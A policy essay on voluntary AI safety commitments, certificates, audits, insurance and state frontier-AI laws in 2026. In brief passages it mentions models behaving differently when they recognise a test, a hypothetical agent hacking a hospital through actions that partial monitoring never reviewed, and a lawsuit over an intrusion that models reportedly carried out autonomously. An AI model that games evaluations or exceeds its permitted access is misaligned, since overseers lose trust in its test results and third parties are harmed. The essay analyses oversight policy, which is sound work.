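Critics of AI certificates fear that people will read "certified" as "safe", and the names of some existing schemes make that more likely. Someone who sees an "AI Trust Mark" on a Samsung service might reasonably think that experts have found the company's AI trustworthy in general. A resident of Gyeonggi who hears of the province's "AI trust certification" may well assume that someone has tested its chatbots. Buyers who rely on a mark may also stop asking their own questions, which would make a weak certificate worse than none.

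Without certificates, buyers rely on advertising from a seller that has tested the product however it likes. A narrow, dated claim from an independent certifier is better, mainly because others can prove it wrong, which they can't do with a claim that an agent is "trustworthy". If a certifier states that version 4.2 of an agent leaked data in fewer than 0.1% of replies to ordinary English emails in March, a sceptic with an account and a few thousand emails can check.

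On present evidence, the critics are right about broad certificates. A certifier can use a few thousand tests to support a claim about a frequent and measurable failure in ordinary use, such as leaks or wrong refunds, and can report how much effort a team of attackers spent and what they found. But today's tests, however many are run, can't support a certificate that a frontier model is safe, because the worst failures are rare, someone may be searching for them, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

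Narrow claims can also mislead if the seller chooses them. The seller of an agent that is careful with data but handles refunds badly will apply for a certificate that covers only data. The remedy is a common specification for each type of product, which the Common Criteria adopted in 2014. The scheme's owner could require every customer-service agent to pass tests on leaks, hidden instructions and refunds before its seller may use the mark. It could also print all three results next to the mark, with the version and the expiry date.

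## What makes partners keep voluntary commitments

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise to let outsiders check its models faces no automatic penalty, whereas a seller whose customer-service agent stops meeting certification requirements eventually loses its certificate. The developer has a reason to keep its promise only if someone, such as a journalist, customer, insurer, official or legislature, would notice the breach and impose consequences. The best current example of a voluntary commitment is an accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

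### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accord, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is two pages long, including one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists those who signed it with President Trump on 29 September: Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let US CAISI test its models.

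Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the companies' four commitments at length. The commitments resemble how a large company checks its accounts. Staff run controls that monitor what the models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

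None of this had a date at first. Basu (2026) summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the companies settled some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published them that evening.

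| Commitment of September | Step announced in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models in training and in use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | When the controls must be fully working; which "critical areas" they cover |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, when the audit ends, whether anyone publishes it |
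| Independent committee of the board | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether it reports to anyone outside the company |

The statement's weakest commitment is the board meeting. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to hold the meeting. Semafor, which broke the news, called the accord "nonbinding," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

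The scope of the audit matters more than its date. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer's rule might be to review a tenth of its agents' actions for signs of hacking. An auditor could confirm that staff follow this rule and write a favourable report, even if an agent had hacked a hospital through unreviewed actions. The December statement describes a broader role, in which the auditor will "monitor model safety". A company could probably defend either reading of the auditor's role.

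The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check against. An auditor could spend January helping to draft the standards and would then be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict. She also points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but she is right about the gap. A few weeks of testing at Level 1 on AVERI's scale and several years of monitoring at Level 3 would both satisfy the accord.

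A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who never finishes the audit. None of the four commitments includes publishing the results, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. In January, outsiders may be able to check little more than whether each company has named its auditor.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is a poor fit for the accord because, as of June, its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which have not signed the accord, but did not include Nvidia or Musk's company, which have.

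### Paris and Dumfries House

Nine governments and nine companies signed a broader text on 9 November 2026, which the Dutch government put online the next day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names Britain, Canada, France and Japan among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the companies. Its main promises on testing are:

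- a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with the Network helping to make methods and results more comparable;
- publication of the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format, and a shared repository that anyone can read;
- support from developers for evaluation by qualified independent evaluators.

The last promise commits developers to support such evaluations only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives evaluators one week with a model could therefore continue to do so. The declaration also calls for quick results on verification, but it does not appoint anyone to check whether signatories meet their commitments.

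The declaration promises publication but sets no dates. The Joint Commitment does set dates, but it does not include publication. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so it would be reasonable to ask them to publish the non-sensitive part of their new auditors' findings. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration in Paris (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). It remains open to them.

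The Dumfries House Principles give testers even less to check. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia endorsed them in early December after a meeting with King Charles III, promising models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". In describing the ten principles, LaCasse mentions no tests, auditors or deadlines, and says it is unclear how binding they are.

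### What companies did with earlier promises

American companies had already made similar promises in July 2023, when seven of them gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, including one to have their models tested internally and externally before release. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed.

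OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on securing their model weights against theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they are a lower limit on what the companies did. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it, since a detailed description would help thieves. But customers and officials also have only the public record, and a promise that nobody can check puts little pressure on the company that made it. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without making promises, and OpenAI, for example, might have published much the same material.

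At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Four more companies joined later, and by the end of 2025 METR counted twelve with a published framework, or 60% of the signatories. This kind of promise is easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has put its framework online.

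The quality of the documents is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise. The scores also don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks, because the criteria cover only what the frameworks contain.

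#### How much publicity achieves

Two cases from 2025 suggest that publicity can get a company to publish sooner, but not on time. Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February and promised a revised version within three months. Campaigners noticed when it missed the date in May, and the company published the document in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and its first report on the model's safety about three weeks later, after critics had complained. That summer sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied. In both cases critics could point to a missed date or a missing document. They can use the deadlines of 31 December and 31 January in the same way.

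Publicity has had less effect on the American government. On 9 September 2026, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework for testing frontier models. They made the request in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI regulation. More than a month later, the framework was still secret.

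The chemical industry shows what can happen when promises have no outside check. Its Responsible Care programme began in the United States in 1988 and for years had no independent certification or penalties for poor performance. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with similar plants of non-members up to 2001 and found that membership raised air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. A possible explanation is that the programme's reputation protected members from scrutiny. Unlike the studies of AI pledges, this one had a comparison group, though factories and AI laboratories differ in many ways.

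### Customers

A large customer can refuse to buy, which is a form of pressure that publicity lacks. Common Criteria certificates for IT security mattered largely because governments required them for some purchases. Similarly, a cloud company normally needs FedRAMP authorisation to sell to American federal agencies.

The American government already attaches conditions to the AI it uses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that keeps agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A similar order could require an independent safety test. But nothing in the Joint Commitment links it to federal contracts, and there is no good evidence that any frontier developer has accepted outside testing because a government buyer required it.

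Britain deliberately gave up this incentive by ensuring that its memorandum with Google DeepMind would not affect the company's chances of winning contracts. This protects fair competition but removes a reward for cooperating. The government could avoid the problem by requiring every bidder to take the same test, so that companies would benefit from passing it rather than from friendly relations with the ministry.

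Private buyers could ask for test results too. Desai advises executives to find out who assessed a product, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Few buyers seem to ask now, judging by how rarely buyers of AI testing demand accreditation. A small company that rents a model also has little bargaining power and may have only three or four suppliers to choose from.

### Insurers and courts

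An insurer wants accurate tests because it pays for failures. Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent answers 10,000 emails a day and each leak of a customer's data costs $500. At a leak rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.001 × $500 × 365, or about $1.8 million a year. At 0.01%, it is about $180,000. An insurer that could distinguish an agent with the lower rate from one with the higher rate would offer the safer agent a much lower premium, and the saving would easily pay for the 10,500 tests required.

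A market of this kind is beginning to form for agents. The AI Underwriting Company, which combines insurance with its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, now offers a package with the American accountants' institute. According to Desai, the package pairs AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, and includes new technical tests every quarter. It is too early to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

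This calculation doesn't work for frontier models, because nobody can estimate how often a model will help someone cause an epidemic, and no insurer could pay for the damage. Some insurers are moving away from covering AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. There seems to be no published case of an insurer making a frontier developer's cover depend on outside tests.

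Nuclear power shows that insurance can support self-regulation even where accidents are rare. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The operators' mutual insurer requires membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. But the operators also answer to a regulator that can shut a plant down, so insurance has never been their only reason to meet the institute's standards.

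Lawsuits may eventually make AI developers want insurance and evidence that they took care. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that the models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market flotation that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

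Liability could encourage or discourage thorough testing. A thorough audit would help a developer show that it had taken reasonable care. But if the audit found a problem that the developer failed to fix, it would help the plaintiffs. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a narrow audit, which the accord would allow.

### Favour and displeasure in Washington

The companies that signed the Joint Commitment want several things from the government, including light regulation and permission to export. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Developers benefit greatly from that preference and would put it at risk by openly breaking the accord.

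Officials have also threatened companies. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force is building a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

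Some evidence suggests that government pressure works. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, soon after the export controls on Anthropic's models. Deadlines were added to the Joint Commitment at a meeting with the task force. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline, so officials will know which companies met the deadlines before deciding how the government should handle the technology.

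Pressure of this kind has two weaknesses. Officials may care more about another matter, as when the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain during a dispute over food and industrial goods. Pressure also works badly if officials cannot see what a company is doing. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law. Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, possibly because a threatened factory will promise whatever ends the threat. The task force has so far issued a stern warning and has no inspectors, nearly the opposite of what worked for the factories.

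### Three state laws

While the federal government relies on promises, three states have passed laws for large frontier developers.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

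New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. It is the first state law to also require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

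The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The prospect of an official finding that they broke the law probably gives companies more reason to comply, because customers, investors and plaintiffs could all use it.

SB 53 also turns some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. Developers largely decide what to put in their frameworks, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. If Anthropic wrote "an independent auditor will examine our controls every year" into its framework, California could fine it for skipping a year. This gives developers a reason to promise less. The Illinois audit is harder to avoid because the law requires it regardless of what the company has promised.

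The federal government may still override these laws. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 against state rules that differ from one another, and the White House has proposed that Congress pre-empt state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a database entry based on a copy from July, lists that proposal as not enacted.

### Does cooperation prepare law or postpone it?

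Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that legislators cannot write good rules for a practice that does not exist yet. If a law had required audits of frontier models in 2023, there would have been few auditors, no agreed method and no way to tell a good report from a bad one. Companies and testers can try out practices first, and a law can then require the ones that worked. The accord allows for this, since its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it for a different reason, as a path towards self-regulation.

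SB 53 is good evidence for the supporters' argument. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised a year later to write their own, and in 2025 California made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. By then the legislature could see what the frameworks looked like and what they tended to leave out. The audits under the Joint Commitment could give Illinois similar examples to learn from. If the companies' new auditors finish a first round in 2027, they will know before the state's requirement starts what access they need and how long the work takes.

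Critics reply that promises give politicians an excuse to wait. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes, and reports that the president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the risks cannot be reduced without legal liability and regulation.

The veto of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, gives the critics some support. The bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He also cited forthcoming guidance from the American AI safety institute, which depended on voluntary agreements with developers. The first state audits will now begin in Illinois, two years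 later than they would have under SB 1047.

The threat of federal law is probably greater now than when the companies signed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have all recently said what they think AI legislation should contain. The companies agreed to their deadlines a month after the election. They may have wanted to show that a law was unnecessary, or to have a working practice ready when Congress wrote one. Their lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of their motive than anything in the accord. A company that wants workable law should be willing to accept a law that makes its own audit compulsory, while one that wants delay will cite the audit as a reason to override Illinois law.

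On this record, voluntary practice has helped legislators decide what to require and has probably delayed some of the requirements. A legislature can limit the delay by passing a requirement early with a later start date. Illinois did this with its audit requirement, which gives the companies and their auditors about eighteen months from the law's signing to practise.
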